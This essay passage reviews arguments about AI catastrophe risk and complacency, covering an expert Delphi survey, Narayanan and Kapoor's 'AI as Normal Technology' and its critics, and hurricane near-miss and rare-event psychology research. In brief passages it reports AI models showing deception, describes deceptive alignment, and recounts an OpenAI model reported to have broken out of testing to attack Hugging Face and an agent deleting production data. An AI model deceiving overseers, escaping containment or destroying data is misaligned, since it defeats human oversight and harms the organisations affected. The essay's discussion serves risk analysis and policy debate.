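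Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, consider harms that may never appear in a record of incidents. In their example, a user keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user may find other explanations harder to consider. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable answer in a sample. They add that such harm is hard to establish, since a lonely user may have become lonely because of the chatbot, turned to it because of loneliness, or both.

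They use research on social media as a guide to what to measure, and don't claim that the harm is already happening. They also cite studies in which AI companions briefly made people less lonely. They think that attention to vivid catastrophes helps hide accumulative harms, which is nearly the reverse of the complacency claim, though a person could neglect both kinds of harm.

### What 272 experts estimated

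Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. The experts considered 24 types of AI risk but estimated severity only for those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each type.

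For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", began at one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies keep their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

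| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

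"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse or the system's own failure. "False information" covers AI systems that inadvertently mislead people. The five exclude two separate categories, one for deliberate disinformation and one for cheating and fraud. The intervals are wide and several overlap, so the order of the risks is uncertain. The ranking by average severity also leaves out environmental harm, which was given a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

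The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and all 24 at least a 5 per cent chance even with mitigations. They gave these answers after three years of AI scams, fakes and cheating, and that experience evidently did not reassure them much. They also expected reasonable precautions to reduce the largest risks by about half.

The figures don't measure tail risk in the sense of harm beyond repair, though. The scale in MIT FutureTech's online version of the results covers ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy, and the experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", presumably because that comes to $100 billion over five years. By this reasoning, many manageable harms can add up to a catastrophe. The $20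 billion figure is far above the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI, although the expert meant the whole world and the FBI's figure is probably too low. Another expert gave loss of human agency a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, citing "gradual disempowerment", which is closer to accumulative risk than to a sudden disaster.

The probabilities for different risks also cannot be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, and 10 per cent if they all described the same event. The actual figure is hard to place between these because the categories overlap and some risks contribute to others. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competition between developers is "an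 instrumental risk that creates other risks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and MIT Sloan warns against calculating one.

There are good reasons to suspect the estimates are too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, rather than forecasters with a proven record. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be unusually worried, and that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but these were for much larger catastrophes, in one case 800 million deaths rather than one million. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk and not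 only AI, a comparison the study did not make. If they would stay about the same, experts may simply have come to associate AI with dangers that already existed.

MIT Sloan quotes Neil Thompson, another of the researchers, as saying that a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. Even a 1 per cent risk over five years would be serious, though some critics object to basing policy on such probabilities. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. They could start from past cases for cybercrime, but they had no historical rates for misaligned AI or dangerous capabilities.

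## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who counted election deepfakes, argue for normalization in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. In it, they explain why they think governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe at all.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is a tool rather than something like a new species, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

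### Slow change and human control

The argument begins with the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and individuals and organisations then change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think this last stage takes decades, however fast the methods improve. Electric power did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Generative AI also seemed to have changed work little by August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used it but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

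Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, from the health software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could flag cases that doctors had already recognized. Because complex models can fail in ways that testers don't anticipate, regulators and institutions slow their adoption in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor think most risk arises when people deploy AI, so slow deployment also gives institutions time to adapt.

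Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that people and organisations will keep control. In their view, humans owe their power to tools, and AI will be one of those tools, so AI alone is unlikely to far outperform people who work with it, except at tasks like chess where speed is decisive. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, people can control AI mostly through familiar engineering, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They expect companies to want these controls anyway, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

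### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor put responsibility for accidents mainly on the companies that build and deploy AI, with regulation where market incentives fall short. They acknowledge that one company could become so large that its failure would be disastrous, for example if a single agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. This is one reason they want to keep power over AI spread out.

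In an arms race, rivals deploy AI with too little oversight because they fear losing to each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines, where companies neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost. More recently, among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only a few companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because harms were hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow. They also leave out military AI. More importantly, the older industries became safer only after years of accidents, and society can't rely on that process when the harms are irreparable.

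Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI models usually lack the context to recognise misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training the model to refuse harmful requests gives only weak protection. Defences at later stages of an attack are stronger. Email filters and secure browsers protect against fraud, and sellers of biological materials can screen their customers.

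Misalignment means that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of these risks. They give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get control of anything important. This argument is good for clumsy systems but much weaker for *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call this an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception.

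### Resilience, and why they reject the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and falling training costs would force governments to adopt ever harsher controls. It also argues that restrictions would leave more of the world dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone.

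Many of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help whether or not AI is a normal technology. These include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and funding for research on risks. But they also want to promote competition, including through open-weight releases, and they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend promoting competition cautiously while staying ready to change course. This advice is hard to follow with open-weight models, because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

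Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe because of how forecasters arrive at them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. For AI catastrophe there are no similar past events and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Multiplying such an estimate by the size of the harm makes a policy look more rigorous than it is. The policy's costs and benefits are uncertain too, and sometimes it is unclear even whether an effect would be a cost or a benefit. They also argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

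They also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course or not, and further measurements settled which. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if it resembles the asteroid, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category.

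The criticism of the numbers is fair, and it also applies to the 272 experts' estimates in the Delphi study. But governments still have to decide how much precaution to take, and a decision to do little also rests on a judgement about the risk. The asteroid comparison is reassuring only if researchers can assess the risk from AI in time. Astronomers could track YR4 years before it would arrive, but researchers may not be able to learn how a very capable system behaves until somebody has built one.

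Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their essay as an account of the median outcome, and tail risks are by definition far from the median. A reader could accept every prediction in the essay as the most likely outcome and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

### What the authors clarified later

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to correct some misreadings. They stressed that powerful technologies affect society unpredictably. Many people had predicted AI-driven election manipulation, which had not materialised, while "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers. They had earlier presented resilience as the way to deal with potentially catastrophic risks, and wrote that they should have been clearer about its role in dealing with more diffuse ones.

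The guide is more confident about safety than the original essay. It claims that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But it concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if *recursive self-improvement* is achieved, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Elsewhere the guide argues that the framework would survive self-improvement, because many limits on AI lie outside the technology. These positions are compatible, but the footnote allows for much more tail risk.

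Kapoor and Narayanan made a more substantial revision after an exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised the essay, found that its economic case fitted the evidence, and asked what would follow if it were wrong. They replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore protects jobs far better than it protects against misuse. The case for safety from misuse has to rest on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how much governments invest in defence.

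In the reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also define the "extraordinary" government interventions they oppose. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it worked as well as it did partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck. They also recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

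"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't reject every restriction. It describes limits on chip exports as modest and says that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. It also accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but asks for a stronger justification. That demand is least convincing when the harm would be irreparable.

### Criticisms and replies

Thompson's main worry is the speed of progress. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) replied that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. He takes self-improvement seriously but doubts that it would quickly lead to superintelligence. New medicines, for example,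 need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing removes that delay.

This is a good reply about cures and jobs, but a much weaker one about attacks, as the concession about attackers implies. Someone who wants to spread a disease doesn't have to wait for drug trials, as a company that wants to sell a medicine does.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that building a biological weapon takes more than information. Attackers also need materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can make an attack harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. The original essay argues that general defences against bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI, and that the danger is no more an "AI risk" than an internet risk.

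This is reassuring only if the defences are already strong. If AI removes one obstacle, more people reach the next, and the remaining obstacles have to stop all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the long-standing complaint that governments invest far too little in preventing pandemics. They estimate that restricting AI would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. That could be enough time to patch important software, but probably not to build a national system for screening DNA orders. Their reply is a good argument for starting to build biological defences immediately, but it does little to show that the world is safe in the meantime.

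*Locked Down*, an essay written after the agent incidents of summer 2026, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. It warns that today's most dangerous capabilities will eventually appear in open-source models unless somebody intervenes, and that companies are now applying to biology the techniques they refined on software. Both sides expect dangerous capabilities to spread, but they disagree about whether this makes restrictions futile or urgent.

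Critics have also attacked the two predictions about human ability. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argued that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people forecast with data and tools, and that chance limits everyone's accuracy. But they also expect advances in AI to improve human performance. If human forecasters may use the AI they are competing against, it is hard to see what result would prove the prediction wrong.

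The prediction about persuasion is similarly narrow. An AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers wouldn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often donate voluntarily. Scams would be a better test, since victims act against their own interests. But the FBI's figures don't show whether an AI persuades more victims than a human scammer would.

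### The essay's markers in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The table compares some of their expectations with evidence from 2026.

| Expectation in the essay | Evidence by 2026 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects are gradual | Thompson reports average growth, unemployment under 5 per cent and more jobs for radiologists | Good |
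| Unreliable agents are slow to take over real-world work | Narayanan reports that accuracy rose sharply over about two years, but reliability by only 5 to 10 percentage points | Good, with a complication |
| AI helps defenders in cybersecurity more than attackers | Kapoor and Narayanan now think AI "might once again upset" the balance | Weaker than in 2025 |
| Systems that behave badly fail early tests before they can do serious harm | An OpenAI model broke out of testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Locked Down* | Poor |

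Even critics accept much of the economic case. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035.

Agents have become much more persistent, which complicates the argument. Writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They still counted the experiment among "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Agents' reliability lags behind their persistence, which is good news for people who fear for their jobs but less reassuring for safety, because companies have deployed unreliable agents anyway. Narayanan mentions cases in which an agent deleted a firm's production data.

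Self-improvement would be the clearest sign that AI is not a normal technology, and some evidence on this point supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Their August 2026 essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", listed on their *At a glance* page, relies on two case studies, so it is early evidence about current systems and only weak evidence about those of 2028.

The Hugging Face attack is the most awkward case for them. Their guide claims that AI's risks are realised "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but OpenAI was still testing this internal model. None of the essays listed on *At a glance* is about the attack, so we can only infer their likely reply from earlier work. They could say that the company gave an agent more access than it needed, which is an ordinary security failure with ordinary remedies. They could also count running an agent with a route to the internet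 as deployment.

Both replies are reasonable, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But if deployment includes AI companies' use of AI in their own laboratories, much of it is no longer slow. A hospital may take years to trust a new system, whereas a developer can run its newest agents as soon as it has trained them. The attack weakens the claim that slow adoption will give people time to learn how to control AI, though it doesn't refute the claim that they can control it.

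The resilience agenda also depends on people finding out about such events. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that limits on the European reporting duty could leave similar incidents unreported.

### Whether this is complacency

Narayanan and Kapoor's position mostly isn't complacent. They want governments to spend more on defences, gather more evidence and protect people who report problems, which is more precaution than most countries take now. They argue mainly from the history of other technologies and from specific mechanisms, rather than from the fact that society has coped with AI scams and fakes.

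Their discussion of cybersecurity comes closest to the reasoning in the complacency claim. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years, and ask whether AI calls for extraordinary measures if society has already adapted to those tools. They explain that society coped because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, which makes this better evidence than a record of success alone. But the explanation doesn't carry over to pathogens, because nobody can protect people from a pathogen as quickly as they can patch a browser.

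Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to defend on how well prepared the world is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan asked how prepared we are for catastrophic risks and answered, "We have work to do but we're on track." A year later, he and Kapoor called the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. If resilience is the main defence and governments aren't building it, "on track" was too optimistic by their own standard. They now warn that governments which fail to invest in resilience may be forced into the extraordinary measures they want to avoid.

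People can use the essay to justify doing less than it recommends, because its argument against restrictions is easy to quote without the expensive part about public investment. The documented uses are mostly about business, though. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries had begun to doubt their own approach because of the hype, and found that the essay supported it. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* recommends the idea to managers as a way to use their experience of managing technology risks. The essay has also reached opinion columns in the New York Times and an article in the Economist. None of these uses shows an official or a company dropping a safeguard against catastrophe because of the essay.

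In policy debates, people can use "normal" to describe positions that Kapoor and Narayanan don't hold. Thompson wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as normal and let the chipmaker Nvidia export powerful chips to China, but Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest measure on which reasonable people differ. Similar language also appears in arguments about different questions. In the opinion piece *The government has no business in AI*, Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that AI is "not a special case" that justifies state production. Someone could agree with this objection to public ownership and still want strict safety rules.

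People can form the everyday impression that AI is ordinary without reading the essay, but its title may encourage that impression. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to replace much human work within decades. Watters (2026) also examines the word as rhetoric in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but wouldn't have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as exceptional.

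Some readers seem to like the essay's conclusion more than its argument. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, want it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that interest surged after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many users. They found this strange, because they predict slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing quickly. A reader who decides that AI is normal because a new chatbot was disappointing has learnt little about catastrophic risk, and may change their mind when the next one is impressive.

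## Experiments on near misses and rare events

Most people will judge AI by their own experience of it rather than by comparing it with electricity. Psychologists have studied how experience changes the precautions people take against other dangers, especially hurricanes. The studies below are the best experimental support for the complacency claim, though none of them involved AI.

### Hurricanes that missed

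In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people feel safer after a near miss, such as a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches their city, even though it gives them little reason to feel safer when the next storm comes.

In Dillon and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance than those who did not. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate from a hurricane, while the researchers varied the statistical probability of damage. Near-miss information again made people less cautious, an effect the researchers call strong.

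A press release on Newswise adds that participants saw less risk after a near miss even when they had information suggesting the risk was high. This makes their choices harder to defend as sensible learning, because someone who knows how likely a storm is to damage a house learns almost nothing more from hearing that an earlier storm missed it by luck.

Both experiments included members of the public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters, whom the press release describes as experts. Near misses made both groups less careful. If near misses involving AI have the same effect, regulators and safety staff may become less careful along with the public.

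The reason for the effect is less clear. In the press release, Dillon suggests that lucky outcomes come to look like "more of a sure thing", which sounds like a change in how likely people think a disaster is. But in *Close encounters*, a later summary of the research, she says she and her colleagues believe that near misses change how dangerous an event feels, rather than how likely it seems. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) points to optimism. Participants became more optimistic in general after reading about a harmless near miss, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions. Their willingness to take risks did not change.

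If near misses change how dangerous something feels, a survey of complacency about AI could miss the effect by measuring only how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone might keep answering "5 per cent" for years while becoming less willing to do anything about the risk.

### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied three situations: a household deciding whether to evacuate, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. Participants varied in their expertise with such hazards. People who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Recognising it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precaution.

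Dillon calls these *resilient* and *vulnerable* near misses. The same event can be either. After a hurricane weakens at the last moment, residents might conclude that their city can withstand hurricanes, or that it narrowly escaped disaster. Signs of harm make the second conclusion more likely.

This seems to partly support each side of the AI dispute, but the evidence for the familiarity claim is weaker. Dillon and Tinsley report that in the 2015 experiment, people who knew of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than both people who knew of one with obvious bad consequences and people who had no information about a near miss. So visible harm prevented false reassurance, but the familiarity claim requires it to make people more careful than they would have been with no near miss at all. Dillon's summary doesn't show this either, because it compares vulnerable near misses only with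 resilient ones.

All these experiments come from the same small group of researchers, and they mostly asked people about imagined situations. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* found that hypothetical hurricanes provoked stronger reactions than actual ones, so real near misses could have smaller effects than these experiments found.

A study of real evacuations found almost no sign of complacency. Dillon describes how Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect in South Carolina in 1996. Some residents had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, and then had to decide whether to leave again for Hurricane Fran. Dow and Cutter concluded that the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor role in those decisions.

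One false alarm doesn't necessarily make people ignore the next warning, which is mildly reassuring about failed AI forecasts such as the 2024 warnings about election fakes. But coastal residents know that hurricanes change course, so they may forgive a weather forecaster more easily than they would forgive someone who predicted the collapse of democracy.

### Before and after Hurricane Dorian

In 2019, Hurricane Dorian grew into a Category 5 storm, the strongest class, as it approached Florida, but never made landfall there. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports telephone interviews with 871 residents of flood-prone areas during the five days when the storm threatened them. Several months later, 255 of them answered a second survey.

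Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. A drop of this size would be unlikely if nothing had changed (p = 0.017). People also became less concerned about the consequences of a flood and gave lower estimates of its probability and cost, but these changes were small enough to be due to chance. Testing four measures raises the odds that at least one will drop by chance, and a strict correction for this would put even the fall in worry just short of significance.

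The larger problem is that nobody interviewed these residents before Dorian threatened them. People worry more about floods when a hurricane is approaching, and their worry may simply have returned to its usual level afterwards. To find a near-miss effect, we would need to know whether worry fell *below* that level. The survey is consistent with the laboratory experiments, but it would probably have produced much the same results if near misses had no effect.

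The sample was also unusual. Only 12 per cent of the people the interviewers approached took part in the first survey, and 49 per cent of participants were 65 or older, about twice the share in Florida's coastal counties. Some people answered the second survey online rather than by telephone, which might itself have changed their answers.

Two other findings are more useful for the dispute about AI. People whose homes had flooded were more worried and concerned about flooding, and thought it more likely, than people whose homes had not. Knowing that Dorian might hit their area made much less difference. This supports the familiarity claim for a single hazard, and suggests that suffering harm matters more than hearing about it. But people whose homes had flooded were also more likely to become less worried and concerned after Dorian. This may be only because they started out more worried,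 which left more room for a decrease.

The other finding was that residents who trusted local officials to limit flooding were less concerned about it. This fits the claim that people become complacent about AI because institutions seem to cope. However, trust had no clear relationship with the other three measures, and relying on officials who do limit floods isn't complacent.

### Learning odds from experience

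Most experience of AI is uneventful, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe or a summary. Research on *decisions from experience*, in which people learn the odds by trying something repeatedly, is closer to this situation than research on near misses.

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the problem with a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents can read this figure and worry. Doctors know it too, but they have also vaccinated many children, usually without seeing a seizure.

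Hertwig and colleagues tested whether the source of information matters by giving 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money. Twenty-five students from each group answered each problem. The table gives four of the six problems.

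| First option | Second option | Rare event | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Certain loss of 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain gain of 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain gain of 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

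In each case, the students who learned by clicking chose as if the rare event mattered less. In the first row, which is the most relevant to AI, twice as many students accepted a small chance of a large loss when they had learned about it from experience.

One reason is that they stopped early. The median student clicked only 15 times per problem, across both buttons. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of never seeing it in *n* draws is:

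(1 − p)^n

The chance of never seeing a 10 per cent event in seven draws is 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent. In the problem where students had a 10 per cent chance of winning 32 points, the median student drew seven times from that option, and 18 of the 25 never saw the prize. Rarer events are much easier to miss. The chance of never seeing a 1 per cent event is 82 per cent after 20 draws and still 37 per cent after 100.

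Small samples can lead people to underestimate or overestimate the chance of a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, with a 10 per cent chance of the rare event on each draw. On average they should see it twice, and 285 of them see it exactly twice. Another 392 see it once or never and will probably underestimate its chance, while 323 see it more than twice and will probably overestimate it.

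No one has yet experienced an AI catastrophe, so there is no equivalent of the flooded homeowners in Florida, whose experience could raise their neighbours' estimates of the risk. Victims of AI scams can warn others about scams, but they have no experience of losing control of an AI system or of an engineered pandemic.

People do hear warnings about these dangers, though, and people who decide from descriptions, such as warnings, tend to give rare events too much weight. Someone who has read about AI extinction but never used a chatbot might therefore be too worried, while a daily user who ignores the news might be too relaxed. Hertwig and colleagues didn't give any group both descriptions and experience, so we can't tell from their experiment how someone weighs frightening warnings against years of uneventful use.

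Researchers also disagree about why experience has this effect. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggest that sampling error explains it, because people can't give proper weight to something they rarely or never saw. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) discusses this suggestion and argues that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error would explain. If sampling error is the whole explanation, accurate information about the odds might solve the problem, but if Barron and Ursino are right, people may neglect a rare danger even when they have seen it as often as its odds would predict.

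The stakes in the experiment were much smaller than in any real disaster. A prize of 32 points was worth 64 cents, and the rarest event had a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring. People may well think harder about a danger that could kill them, but they would still be judging from small samples, which is a bigger problem the rarer the event.

### Getting used to unusual weather

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied habituation outside the laboratory. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many in each county and week were about the weather. They then compared temperatures with the 1981–1990 averages for the same place and time of year.

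People posted more about the weather when it was unusual, but the extra posts disappeared if the unusual weather kept recurring. In cold conditions, a week 3°C colder than the old average was no longer remarkable after about five years of similar weeks. People seemed to stop remarking on hot, humid weather even faster, although that estimate was less precise. They appeared to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

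People might have gone silent because they had adapted, for instance by buying warmer clothes, and the cold no longer bothered them. Or they might have come to expect the cold while disliking it as much as before. To tell these apart, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made posts more negative, and this effect had not faded after five to ten years, so people had stopped talking about weather that still made them unhappy.

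Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for a future with high emissions. The United States becomes much hotter over the century relative to 1981–2010, but most years are only slightly warm relative to what people would be used to, and 26 per cent feel cooler than usual. The projection assumes that people will keep adjusting at the same speed, even to temperatures that nobody in their area has experienced.

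Teachers who are resigned to AI-written essays could follow the same pattern. Fewer news stories or complaints would then be poor evidence that anyone had solved the problem or that people had stopped caring. The drop would still matter for policy, because legislators can easily ignore a problem that nobody mentions. Moore and colleagues raised this concern about climate change but did not test whether less comment led to less pressure for action.

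The five-year figure shouldn't be applied to AI. A given week comes only once a year, so five years of cold Januaries may amount to only a few repetitions. People can see several AI-generated videos in a day and might get used to them within months. But the videos keep changing, and a new kind of fake could seem remarkable again.

### From hurricanes to AI

A scam that a bank stops isn't a near miss in the sense these researchers use. Only luck had protected Dillon and colleagues' participants, so they were wrong to relax, whereas a payment check that stops a scam gives people evidence of how well it will work against similar scams. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who relax because defences worked, even if those people relax too much.

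The near-miss experiments are more relevant when people mistake luck for good defences, which is easy to do from the outside. A customer whose money is safe may not know whether the bank blocked a criminal or the criminal made a typing error. On a larger scale, a voter who credits the authorities for the limited damage from election fakes in 2024 is treating a harmless outcome as evidence of resilience, much as the participants did with hurricanes.

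A bigger gap is that the experiments only test how people respond to repeats of the same hazard. After a hurricane misses them, for example, people are less careful about the next hurricane. The complacency and familiarity claims both depend on people applying their experience with one danger, such as fraud, to another, such as pathogens.

*Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* uses a survey in which 1,605 people compared the severity of different kinds of weather in 2022 with earlier years. People who had experienced more record-breaking hot days were more likely to think that daytime heat had become worse. Those days had no clear effect on their views of floods, hurricanes or wildfires, or on their belief in climate change. Experience of one hazard apparently did little to change people's views of the others or of climate change, which connects these hazards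 much as AI connects scams and engineered pathogens.

This weakens both claims but doesn't refute them. The estimated effect on perceptions of hurricanes was about 70 per cent as large as the effect on perceptions of heat, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so some spillover is possible. The survey also asked only whether weather had become worse, not how much people feared it or what they would do about it. People may also group AI dangers together more readily than types of weather, because the same companies and products appear in news about all of them.

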